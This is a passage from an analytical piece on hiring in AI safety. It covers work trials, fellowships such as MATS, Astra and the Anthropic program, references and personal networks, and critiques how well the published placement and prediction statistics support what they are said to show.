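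Few employers publish what they pay for work trials. Palisade's job paid $5,000 a month, so two weeks at that rate would come to about $2,300. A week at the salaries FAR.AI advertises for research engineers would come to between $1,900 and $3,700. *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, an earlier FAR.AI posting, asked for a trial of one to two weeks. FAR.AI had 12 staff then and has more than 40 now, so it may have changed this simply because it has more candidates.

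The only published figure for how many trials end in a job seems to be Open Philanthropy's. It hired four of its 12 participants, or 33%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. It paid three months of severance to those it turned down. If severance equaled salary, the trial and severance together came to about 15 months of salary for each person hired. Open Philanthropy decided not to run another trial of that size in 2019, and Muehlhauser expected to try out far fewer people each year, with a program tailored to each one.

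METR, FAR.AI and Palisade don't appear to have published a comparable share. A candidate who has to use vacation for a trial would have good reason to ask for that figure.

Other teams hire without a trial. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how a group at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, hired seven researchers at once. The group paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, and graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thinks the group could have judged research ability about as well using only this test and references, with interviews mainly checking fit. The tests cost about $10,000, which would pay for roughly three to five one-week trials at FAR.AI's salaries. He gave this opinion only a few months after the team formed, so he couldn't yet know whether a trial would have changed whom they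 hired.

### What a trial adds to a test

A test has to be clear enough to finish and grade, so it leaves out one of the harder parts of research, working out an unclear problem. In the example above, the team's description of the problem was incomplete, and the better candidate found that out by asking. A candidate working alone on a take-home usually can't ask, and in an interview asking has no downside. In a trial, the team can see whether someone asks too early, before looking at the code, or too late, after losing two days.

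A trial also shows how candidates respond to comments on their code and whether they promptly tell colleagues about a bad result. Candidates see how the team treats them, too, and may decide they don't want the job.

Several days of work are better evidence than one. Suppose that the quality of someone's work on one day correlates at 0.2 with its quality on another. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the average over two days a reliability of 0.33, over five days 0.56, and over ten days 0.71. These figures probably overstate the benefit of long trials, because every day has the same project and the same supervisor. If the project is a dead end, a second week on it mostly reflects the same bad luck. The employer might learn more from a second small task under a different colleague.

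Even a long trial gives little evidence of whether someone can choose a research direction. It can take months to learn that a question was a good one, and the team has normally chosen the question before the candidate arrives. MATS fellows spent ten weeks on research in early 2024, and almost all of those who stayed on did so because they had only just built up momentum. According to MATS, they were still far from publishable results. If so, a two-week trial can show how candidates work, but not much about their research results.

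Unfamiliar work is harder to judge in a short trial, as Open Philanthropy found in 2018. Muehlhauser doubted that the team could judge most late-stage candidates in less than four to six weeks, even with improvements. The team learned little from some of the trial tasks, though it had tried to make them concrete and relevant. A programmer joining a project with clear standards is much easier to judge in a week.

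An employer also has to check how much of the trial an AI agent could do. *Nepenthe*, a search for consulting firms that could take on AI safety work, gave firms three days to implement a method for removing knowledge from a model. Five of the eight that finished got at least a conditional recommendation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30% to 40% on the same task and failed. Developers have released much stronger models since those two came out in August 2025, so the result may be out of date. The method is still worth copying, and an employer could run current models on its own trial task before every hiring round.

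### Who can't take part, and other problems

People with jobs find trials hardest to fit in. Two days is manageable for many of them, but two weeks can use up most of a year's vacation, and three months means resigning. Parents and other carers may also need someone to cover for them while they travel. Open Philanthropy's severance reduced the risk of leaving a job, but five of the 17 people it invited still didn't take part. One of the five may have been the applicant it hired without a trial, but the other four would still be about a quarter of those invited. The withdrawal rate for the whole process was very low, but it is a poor guide to how many people decline trials, because most applicants never got that far.

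FAR.AI may offer another test of fit to people who can't attend, but doesn't say what it consists of. A part-time trial spread over several weekends would give the employer most of the same evidence, though not the time with colleagues. If the alternative is only another interview, the employer will learn less about people with jobs or children than about other candidates, and a cautious employer may prefer the candidates it has seen at work.

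Immigration rules also keep some candidates out of paid trials. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2018 would have needed a visa to work in the US, as would 30% of the 58 who did best on its tests. A visa tied to one employer, such as the American H-1B, generally doesn't let its holder do a paid trial for another. METR makes its payments subject to visa and other restrictions. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries, so it could hold trials remotely too, though it would see less of how candidates work with others.

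The contract can be awkward even without a visa problem. A contractor has to handle their own tax and may need permission from their current employer to do outside work. If the team directs the work closely, the tax authorities may treat the person as an employee even if the contract calls them a contractor. The two sides also have to agree on who owns the code and whether the candidate can publish it. A standard agreement solves most of these problems for candidates in one country, but a small nonprofit considering people from several countries may need a version for each.

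Short trials also favor people who already know the tools. FAR.AI encourages applications from software engineers who are new to machine learning. If one of them spends two days of a five-day trial learning the team's training library, only three remain for the problem itself, while someone from a similar team gets nearly five. Coding agents have presumably narrowed this gap, and the employer can narrow it further by sending the code in advance or adding a paid, unscored day or two of preparation. It can also look at how much the candidate improved between the first day and the last, which is more relevant for a newcomer.

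Trials are also stressful for candidates. Open Philanthropy's participants found theirs more stressful than the organization had realized, and didn't know how it would evaluate their projects. In 2023, critics of Redwood Research wrote that they had heard of trials there lasting up to four months, and of people strained by constant evaluation and uncertainty. They accepted that trials are among the more reliable ways of judging fit, but wanted Redwood to set a fixed length for them, state its expectations and review people formally. These changes would take little effort and should also give the employer better evidence, because a candidate who is afraid of looking ignorant will ask fewer questions and so show less of how they would normally behave.

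The team's own judgment can also suffer. After two weeks of working with and helping someone, colleagues may not want to reject them, and rejection then feels more like firing them. There is no published evidence on how often this happens in alignment hiring, but data from the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort hint that supervisors can be too optimistic. Mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company within a year. About nine months after the program, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 fellows who had stayed on, and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so.

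The comparison isn't quite fair to the mentors, because they said what fellows could achieve, and fellows who got a job straight away wouldn't have stayed on. Still, an employer can guard against attachment by writing down beforehand what would count as success, and by giving a vote to someone who has seen only the work.

### Fellowships as longer trials

A fellowship lasting several months avoids some of these problems, because newcomers have time to learn the tools and a supervisor can keep watching a project after a bad month. But it is even harder for people with jobs, since few can take months off. Redwood Research once listed possible hiring among its reasons for running REMIX, a short program on how language models work internally. Critics later wrote that many REMIX projects had too little mentorship. If they were right, a weak result in REMIX was poor evidence of the participant's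 ability, as it would be in any fellowship with a busy mentor.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the clearest case of a fellowship used as a trial, because fellows work on the company's own safety questions with its staff as mentors. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show they would be a good fit. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 need strong Python skills but no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. Observing four months of work is most useful for assessing applicants with few credentials.

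Astra, run by Constellation, pairs fellows with senior mentors for about five months. Its latest program runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. MATS mentors come from many organizations, so a fellow's mentor may not work somewhere that is hiring.

| Program | Length | Pay per week | Later jobs, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | $3,850 | 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts got a full-time offer from Anthropic |
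| Astra | About five months | About $1,900 | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250, plus housing and meals | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |

The Anthropic figures in the table come from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The fellowship's pay totals a little over $65,000. Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month. Both programs also provide about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS provides a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the whole 12 weeks.

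MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, down from the 15% it accepted in winter 2023–24. Anthropic and Constellation don't appear to publish their acceptance rates. Some mentors also run a trial before the fellowship. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, Neel Nanda had candidates take a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and used the results to decide whom to accept.

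Anthropic's figures for how many fellows it hires have changed over time. It planned a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 fellows, and later wrote that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time. If the pilot had the planned size, 40% was only four to six people. Another posting, from around the start of 2026, says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer, which is a weaker claim because some people turn offers down. Built In's range of 25% to 50% suggests that the rate for at least one cohort was below 40%. These rates are similar to Open Philanthropy's 33%, and they depend on how many jobs Anthropic has open as well as on how good the fellows are.

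About 75% of MATS fellows enter a second stage, an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS selects them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work from the first 12 weeks. The review is a sensible safeguard against mentors' attachment to their fellows. In 2024, fellows also had to find their own funding, and MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants.

MATS admits one applicant in 20 and later passes about three quarters of those admitted, so most of its selection happens before anyone there has seen the fellows do research. An employer who treats "completed the extension" as a strong sign of quality is therefore relying mostly on the original admission decision.

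### What counts as a placement

The 80% figures for MATS and Astra are much higher than Anthropic's, but they measure how many people work in AI safety, which doesn't require a job at a safety organization. In the 2024 MATS follow-up, 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. MATS's other percentages suggest that six of those 11 were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate and only one worked at a technical safety organization. Three of the 18 (17%) had no work five months after the extension ended.

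That was a single cohort, and hiring in the field has grown since. MATS also sees the extension as a time to produce publishable work, and about 75% of these fellows published something. But in 2024 most of the alumni working in AI safety did not have salaried jobs, which an applicant might not expect after reading that 80% of alumni work in the field.

The 80% figure also refers to different groups of alumni. One MATS announcement for summer 2026 limits it to those who finished before 2025, who have had longer to find work. Other announcements that year apply it to alumni in general. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that 123 people answered, probably about 30% of alumni at the time. Responding was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged, successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

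### Selection or training

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programs in the field, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two had published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The auditor argued that such programs may be measuring how well they select people and presenting it as the effect of their teaching.

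The argument is easy to state exactly. Let $F$ be the share of fellows who later work in AI safety, $W$ the share of those same fellows who would have done so without the program, and $R$ the share of rejected applicants who do so. Then

$$F - R = (F - W) + (W - R)$$

The difference $F - W$ is the program's effect, and $W - R$ is the advantage the fellows already had. If $F$ is 80%, $W$ is 65% and $R$ is 40%, fellows do 40 points better than rejected applicants, but the program accounts for only 15 of those points. Programs publish $F$, but nobody can observe $W$ directly. $W$ is probably high for a program that accepts 5% of its applicants.

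The auditor gave some evidence that many MATS participants would have entered the field without the program. In an alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered anyway. The auditor also asked whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the alumnus's job. If so, the program helped one person but displaced another, and the field gained little.

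A member of MATS's staff replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't try to exclude people who would have made it alone. It picks the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, computing and colleagues. Someone with a better option would presumably have taken it, since MATS pays less than a full-time job at a safety organization and has less prestige. The staff member also cited an older alumni survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. In the same survey, 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. The founder of Apollo Research has said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

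The reply's point about speed is fair, and the example of Apollo is hard to dismiss, because one new organization can matter more than dozens of placements. The argument from better options is weaker. It shows that fellows had no better offer on the day they accepted, which is little evidence of where they would have been 18 months later. Alumni answering the survey had to imagine their lives without a program most of them enjoyed, and the survey combines "possibly" with "probably". The reply also doesn't address who else would have filled the jobs.

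Commenters also suggested that MATS admit some applicants by lottery. MATS objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that a worse cohort would be a significant loss if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that its most important results take six to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but the auditor had proposed looking up what people just above and just below the cutoff are doing now, which would be much less disruptive. Much of that information is public.

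That design fits MATS imperfectly because each stream makes its own choices and no single score decides who gets in. The waiting list would probably make a better comparison. In summer 2026, it had about 63 people whom mentors wanted but couldn't take immediately. Comparing them with the 63 fellows ranked just above them could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share who later work in AI safety, and combining four such cohorts could detect a difference of about 12 points. Some people on the list will join Astra or another fellowship, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds over the next best option. Funders arguably need to know this, but the comparison would miss the program's effect on its few best fellows, who may account for most of its impact.

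The criticism has had some effect. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, published its own impact assessment in response and said it would aim to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort. In September 2026, MATS was advertising for someone to build reliable data on what happens to its fellows. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organization's view of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

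An employer considering a fellowship alumnus has less need to know whether the program selected for the person's skill or taught it, since the person has it either way. The mentor's observations over several months are more useful, but they are hard to compare when every mentor describes fellows differently. MATS has recommended standardized mentor evaluations, which would let an employer compare fellows from different streams without running its own trial.

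## References, referrals and personal networks

A fellowship mentor or former manager has seen far more of a candidate's work than an employer can see during hiring. The employer can ask that person for a reference, usually late in the process. A referral comes earlier, when an employee or contact suggests someone, who then applies or skips a stage. Sometimes the people hiring don't need a recommendation because they have met the candidate at a conference, read their posts or worked in the same building.

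References disadvantage outsiders least, since almost everyone has a former supervisor to list. Referrals can disadvantage them more by affecting who gets considered at all. When evaluators know a candidate, their opinion of that person affects how they read the rest of the application, unless someone hides the names.

### Reference calls

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the nonprofit that gave its applicants a reasoning test, phoned referees while the last four candidates were doing a trial week. The caller asked what the referee and the candidate had worked on together, what the candidate did well and struggled with, how the referee would rate the candidate's performance from 1 to 10, and whether the candidate was among the top 5% of people the referee had worked with at that organization. The last question discourages exaggeration because a referee can truthfully say yes about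 only one colleague in twenty.

EAF found the referees willing to discuss candidates' weaknesses. No call decided whether EAF hired someone, but EAF saw the calls as a low-effort way to learn some of what a longer trial would show.

Employers also need to judge how far to trust a referee's praise. The hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave little weight to academic letters because, they said, every professor calls their students brilliant. They put much more trust in colleagues whose judgment they knew.

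Suppose a fifth of candidates are strong. If a professor praises all the strong ones and 90% of the others, that praise raises the chance that a candidate is strong from 20% to only 22%. If a researcher gives the highest rating to 60% of strong candidates and 5% of the others, that rating raises the chance to 75%. An employer can learn a referee's habits only by seeing how the people that referee recommended turned out, which is easier in a small field.

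Referees can have reasons to oversell a candidate. Professors and fellowship mentors want their people to get good jobs, and a manager may be glad to lose a poor employee. Someone who expects to recommend more people to the same employer has a reason not to oversell, but a professor who will never deal with that employer again lacks that reason. Employers can ask for details of what the candidate did, which are harder to inflate than a rating.

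EAF considered making reference calls earlier, before deciding whom to invite to a trial. One reader objected that early requests for references had put them off applying for jobs, because they didn't want to bother their referees more than a few times. Academics are used to writing letters for first-round applications and can reuse them. Candidates with jobs may also not want their manager to know they are looking. Calling before the trial seems a reasonable compromise, since few candidates are left by then and a bad reference could spare one of them a week-long trial.

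### Why employers turn to people they know

Vetting applicants is much less work when the employer already knows them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants to his new team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Larger employers also have a lot of vetting to do. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews in 2026 with career changers and people who run or recruit for AI safety organizations, mentions one job that attracted 670 applications. Reading them for five minutes each would take about 56 hours. Some applicants had also tailored their résumés so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss the experience they had listed, which makes a trusted colleague's word more valuable.

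The shortage of supervisors adds to the pressure. Trust also matters, especially where staff handle unreleased models or report results that are awkward for their employer.

Nobody seems to have counted how many hires come through personal connections. An organizer who advises career changers guessed in 2025 that 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the movement bypass an open hiring round, and a reader thought the share was over 80% for senior jobs and about 20% for junior ones. Open Philanthropy's recruiter believed that connections led to only a minority of its hires. The earlier *New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on answers from staff at AI safety organizations, mostly in governance and field-building, about hiring for operations and management jobs. All but one said or implied that personal connections were the most common route. Researchers apply to many more open fellowships, so a smaller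 share of them may be hired through connections.

Career advisers tell candidates to network. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) includes advice from a survey of organization leaders to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. Yong and Joseph suggest contacting researchers at the organization before an interview, through a mutual acquaintance if necessary. They add that fellows' mentors often know how particular organizations run interviews. Fellows can therefore prepare with information that equally able outsiders may not get.

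How well hiring acquaintances works depends on how accurately the employer can judge them. Suppose an employer can choose among 20 people it knows or test 100 open applicants who are just as good on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer among 100 is about 2.51 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer among 20 about 1.87. With tests of validity 0.47, the average that Sackett and colleagues found for combinations of methods, the best open applicant should perform about 1.18 standard deviations above average (0.47 × 2.51). The employer's opinion of its acquaintances would need a validity of about 0.63 (1.18 ÷ 1.87) to produce an equally good hire.

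Meeting someone at a few conferences is unlikely to give an opinion that accurate. A former supervisor's opinion might come close, given the earlier estimate that one rating correlates at about 0.77 with true performance, but that estimate applies only to performance in the old job. If people in the network are on average half a standard deviation better than open applicants, opinions of them need a validity of only about 0.36. An employer that doesn't know whether its opinions are accurate enough can invite its acquaintances to an open round and test everyone.

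### Referees and rankings at MATS

Applicants to the tenth MATS cohort could list up to two referees, whom a language model sorted into eight types. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports, for each type, the share of applicants ranked by at least one research stream. The share was highest for applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization, at 19.6% (49 of 250), compared with 7.2% for all other applicants.

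That comparison exaggerates the gap. "Everyone else" includes 412 applicants with no classified referee, and streams ranked only three of them. Many of the 412 had probably dropped out or failed before completing the part of the application about referees, so their low ranking rate is weak evidence that referees matter. The last column below excludes them.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Share ranked | Share ranked among those with only other types |
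|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Unknown | 76 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Academic, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Academic, other sciences and engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
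| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Only two types of referee stand out. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were about twice as likely to be ranked as those with other referees, and applicants with one from an unrelated industry were less than half as likely. In its commentary, MATS also describes government and policy referees as a negative sign, but its own figures show the opposite.

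Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the streams, having an AI safety referee predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.568 (interval 0.533 to 0.607). This means ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have such a referee, since the AUC of a yes-or-no feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares. A model using every referee type and the number of referees reached an AUC of 0.629, below the composite score's 0.68.

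The analysis covers who the referees were but not what they wrote. Mentors could read the references when they ranked applicants, so they may have trusted a colleague's praise. They may also have wanted people with experience in the field, who naturally have referees there.

Being known to a mentor could matter even more. As described earlier, 14 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda failed the composite screen, but streams still ranked eight of them. According to MATS, streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed it and had no special route forward. The trainees' applications reached mentors because someone already knew their work. Hardly any of the other 892 applications did, so those applicants weren't necessarily worse.

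### Referees and mentors' ratings

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at whether fellows with well-connected referees also did better once they had started. It uses the ninth cohort, the only one with data on both referee types and mentors' ratings. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31.

That gap could easily be chance. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.33 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if individual ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.75, which would be very low for a ten-point scale. MATS doesn't give the standard deviation.

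The 40 fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the other 46. This gap is larger, and would pass the same test if the standard deviation were no more than about 1.15. But MATS compared seven types of referee, so one could well stand out by chance. Fellows could list only two referees, so anyone who listed two professors could not list a safety researcher, and the two results are not fully independent. The nine fellows with academic referees from other sciences had the highest average, 7.90, but that group is too small for the result to carry much weight.

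For 59 of these fellows, MATS also had central reviewers' scores for their applications. Those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding whether the fellow had an AI safety referee left the figure at 18.3%. Adding a random number would usually raise it by about a percentage point. The reviewers had scored motivation for AI safety, so they had probably already accounted for whatever the referee's affiliation indicated. Selection may also hide some of the referee's value, as with CodeSignal.

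Even so, MATS recommended showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organization because, according to the MATS overview, this is the type of reference most strongly linked to selection. That is a weak reason, since the aim is to choose people who will do well, and in the only evidence about performance, knowing that an applicant had such a referee added nothing to a careful reading of the application. Highlighting it risks counting the same experience twice and giving connected applicants a further advantage. Showing mentors what the referee wrote would be more useful.

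### Involvement in the community

MATS also asked applicants how they had engaged with AI safety, for how long, and how they would order a set of AI risks. It scored the last answer from 0 to 100 by how closely the order matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives these AUCs:

| Signal | All applicants | Empirical applicants who reached the streams |
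|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference ordering of risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Years of engagement | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Number of kinds of engagement | 0.525 | 0.518 |

Counting courses, programs and other involvement was almost useless. MATS says this is because someone with one substantial project looks the same as someone with three superficial ones. Counting years of engagement was somewhat more useful, although only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer.

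Agreement about risks was the best predictor of ranking. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth for agreement and 15.1% of those in the highest fifth. Among applicants who reached the streams, this question, which takes a few minutes to answer, predicted rankings about as well as the custom coding test (0.606). As with the research-taste test, a higher score may reflect better judgment or only opinions that mentors share.

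The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) studied whether involvement in effective altruism predicted how well 492 applicants did in hiring rounds for eight jobs in 2021 and 2022, none of them in alignment research. Applicants ticked which of 11 statements about their involvement applied to them, such as having attended a conference or led a group. CEA found that each extra tick multiplied the odds of passing the screening interview by 1.21 and of passing the trial task by 1.17. An applicant with the average 17% chance of passing the interview would have about a 20% chance with one more tick and about a 35% chance with five more.

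Part of this effect comes from the first reading of applications, when the hiring manager could presumably see the ticks. CEA counted people who failed that reading as having failed the interview and the trial task too. Even at the first reading, a model using all 11 answers correctly classified only 68% of those who passed and 67% of those who failed. CEA advised hiring managers against filtering strongly on involvement.

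Applicants who said they had chosen a job or degree on effective altruist principles had less than half the odds of passing the trial task. Ben West, who commented on the results for CEA, suspected that people on the edge of the movement say this readily, while committed members hold themselves to a higher standard. Applicants coached by 80,000 Hours, which is somewhat selective about whom it coaches, were not significantly more likely to pass.

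EAF viewed networks more favorably. It found its most promising candidates through its own contacts, those of CEA and 80,000 Hours, and the online effective altruism community. But it had advertised mostly in that community and in a few other groups, such as one for scholarship holders in Germany, so its search can't show that there were no good candidates elsewhere.

### The case against relying on networks

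Someone in Nairobi or São Paulo who has never met a safety researcher has several disadvantages. AI safety jobs and social life are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to Transformer, colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Conferences cost money and may require a visa, and the same can be true of in-person work trials.

Fellowships are meant to help people without connections enter the field, but they are hard to get into. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to an unpublished count cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The paper still forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. Fellows leave with a mentor who can act as a referee, but applicants to MATS who already had a known referee were about twice as likely to be ranked. If a known referee doubled someone's chances at the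 fellowship and again at the job, a person without one at either stage would have a quarter of the chance of getting through both. Part of that advantage reflects real experience, but nobody has measured how much.

Experienced people from other fields face different problems. *New talent is coming to AI safety* quotes or describes five people on the hiring side who independently reported questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Staff at three organizations had trouble judging credentials from outside the community. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote in a comment on the article that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

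Personal networks can also discourage candidates from criticizing how organizations hire. One candidate held back feedback for an organization because it was acting as a reference and was in close contact with other likely employers.

Critics also worry that hiring people who share the employer's views could harm the research. A team may mistake agreement for good judgment, and a weak assumption can survive because everyone who might question it was turned away or never applied. Transformer cites researchers who make this argument about work on AI models that scheme against their developers, much of which comes from a small group of overlapping authors. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within the network it describes.

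### What employers say in reply

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, applied to several safety teams in 2022. When he was rejected, he first suspected that the people who got the jobs were just well connected. After learning who they were, he concluded that they were a better fit. After interviewing dozens of candidates himself, he called the system "mostly meritocratic". He told applicants to improve their core skills and not worry about lacking a big network.

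His account is more persuasive than most because he has been on both sides, but he could make the comparison only because he often knew the people hired. Applicants who didn't know them couldn't check, and he couldn't check on people who never applied.

A hiring manager at a small AI governance group didn't care whether candidates knew the community's people, events or jargon, but they had to have thought seriously about AI risk. That requirement is easier to defend than one for familiarity with the community, because a newcomer can meet it by reading. In the earlier interviews about operations jobs, one organization said it had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved how the organization worked. Other participants thought research managers needed deeper knowledge from the start.

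The career changers' complaints should also be discounted somewhat. *New talent is coming to AI safety* interviewed 18 of them, most of whom came forward after reading the team's previous article about barriers to entry, so people who had moved into the field easily were less likely to take part. The interviews show that the barriers exist, but not how many good candidates they stop.

### Remedies

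Open calls help only if outsiders see them and think they have a chance. EAF had to persuade two of its last four candidates to apply, which suggests that an advertisement alone misses good people even inside the community. It also tried to identify candidates from groups underrepresented on its staff. Direct outreach works best when the employer looks beyond its own contacts, because otherwise it brings in more people like the current staff.

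Hunt, Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager, planned in 2021 to identify communities missing from its applicants and build relationships there. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy, she gave the example of economists at leading universities, who rarely consider leaving academia and mostly hadn't heard of the organization. She hoped to find professors who would refer outstanding students who didn't want academic careers. This would widen the organization's network but wouldn't help students whose professors had no contact with it. Those students can still use her general application form, which lets anyone register interest before a job opens.

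Anonymous grading protects outsiders better once they have applied, but it can't help those who have already lost their place to a referred candidate. Employers should therefore give referred candidates the same first test as everyone else. Otherwise, candidates whose friends are judging them would skip the test.

MATS has proposed standard mentor evaluations that would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. If mentors used a shared scale, employers could check how generously each mentor rates. The evaluations would make getting a good reference depend less on knowing the right person, but only for people who had already won a fellowship place.

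Organizations could also share applicants. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) describes recruiting for the Frame program from lists of people who had agreed to share their profiles with other groups. The recruiter still had to know whom to ask at each group, request its spreadsheet, search it by hand and copy out the names. An employer without the right contact can therefore miss an outsider who has done everything right. A shared database would fix this cheaply if it recorded test results as well as names.

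Referral bonuses are common in other industries, but no alignment organization appears to have published results from using them. A bonus only for staff would mostly reward them for naming people they already know. A bonus open to anyone could reach people outside staff networks, though it would also attract careless recommendations unless the employer paid only after a hire. Employers could compare either kind of bonus with open advertising by recording how each applicant heard about the job and how far they got under anonymous grading.

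## How well selection predicts later performance

Employers rarely rely on a single method, so they need to know how well the whole process predicts good work. No alignment organization appears to have published a comparison of its candidates' scores with their later job performance. The closest evidence comes from MATS, which has compared fellows' applications with their performance in the program.

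### Predicting mentors' ratings

MATS ran a separate regression for each of three cohorts to find the weights on application features that best reproduce the mentors' ratings. The regression for the seventh cohort used five features: the CodeSignal score, level of education, and separate counts of the skills a language model had labeled "Familiar", "Applied" and "Expert". The regressions for the eighth and ninth cohorts added four scores from central reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation for AI safety.

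A regression on so few people explains some of the variation even if the features are meaningless, because the weights adjust to coincidences in the data. With $k$ random features and $n$ people, it explains on average

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

of the variation. The last two columns below use this formula and the standard correction based on it.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variation explained | Expected from random features | Explained after correction |
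|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS concludes that application features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, consistently across cohorts. Its figures for the eighth and ninth cohorts are above 25%, though the average for the seventh to ninth is 23%. After correction, the claim of less than 25% is true, but the cohorts differ a lot. Random features would match the eighth cohort's result about three times in a thousand, the ninth's about one time in ten, and the seventh's more than half the time.

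The sample sizes are also uncertain. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 fellows for the seventh cohort and 58 for the eighth, which would raise the shares expected by chance to 14% and 16%.

The corrected figures assume the best possible weights, which are unknown. Weights fitted to one cohort would predict the next cohort's ratings less accurately. Stein's formula, a standard estimate of this loss, implies that the eighth cohort's weights would explain about 10% of the variation in new fellows' ratings, and that the ninth cohort's weights would explain none. MATS could check this by using the eighth cohort's weights to predict the ninth cohort's ratings.

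The reviewers' four scores are more promising on their own. When MATS compared them with the skill counts, the scores explained 16% of the variation in ratings among 86 fellows in the eighth cohort and 18% among 59 in the ninth. After correction, both figures fall to about 12%, a correlation of about 0.35, while the skill counts explain about 1%. Most of the useful information therefore seems to have come from the reviewers' scores. Neither CodeSignal nor the type of referee helped to predict ratings.

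A correlation of 0.35 is useful if it replicates. If an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on such a score, their later performance would average about 0.6 standard deviations above that of all applicants. With so few fellows, the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.55, and it may be higher among applicants than among fellows because of range restriction.

### Predicting publications

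MATS also used application features to predict which fellows would publish after the program. It reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, which it calls a moderate signal, but warns that it tested the models on the same people it used to build them. The last column below shows the estimated AUC for models built and tested the same way on random features, assuming MATS's models used every feature it lists.

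| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Reported AUC | Rough AUC from random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The models did no better than random numbers would have, so they provide no real evidence that applications predict publishing. MATS says the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most in the eighth and ninth cohorts, and recommends keeping it. People who have published before are probably more likely to publish again, but the evidence for that in this analysis comes from 23 fellows who published.

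The model for the eighth cohort also leaves out most of its fellows, including many of the most successful. MATS counts each fellow under the latest cohort they belonged to, and those who stayed for the extension appear to have separate cohort numbers. The model therefore covers 21 people, while another 75 are listed under the extension. Of the extension fellows, 63% had published, compared with 48% of the 21.

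Fellows in the sixth cohort had about two years to publish, but those in the ninth had only about six months, so the ninth cohort's model mostly predicts who publishes quickly.

### What mentors' ratings measure

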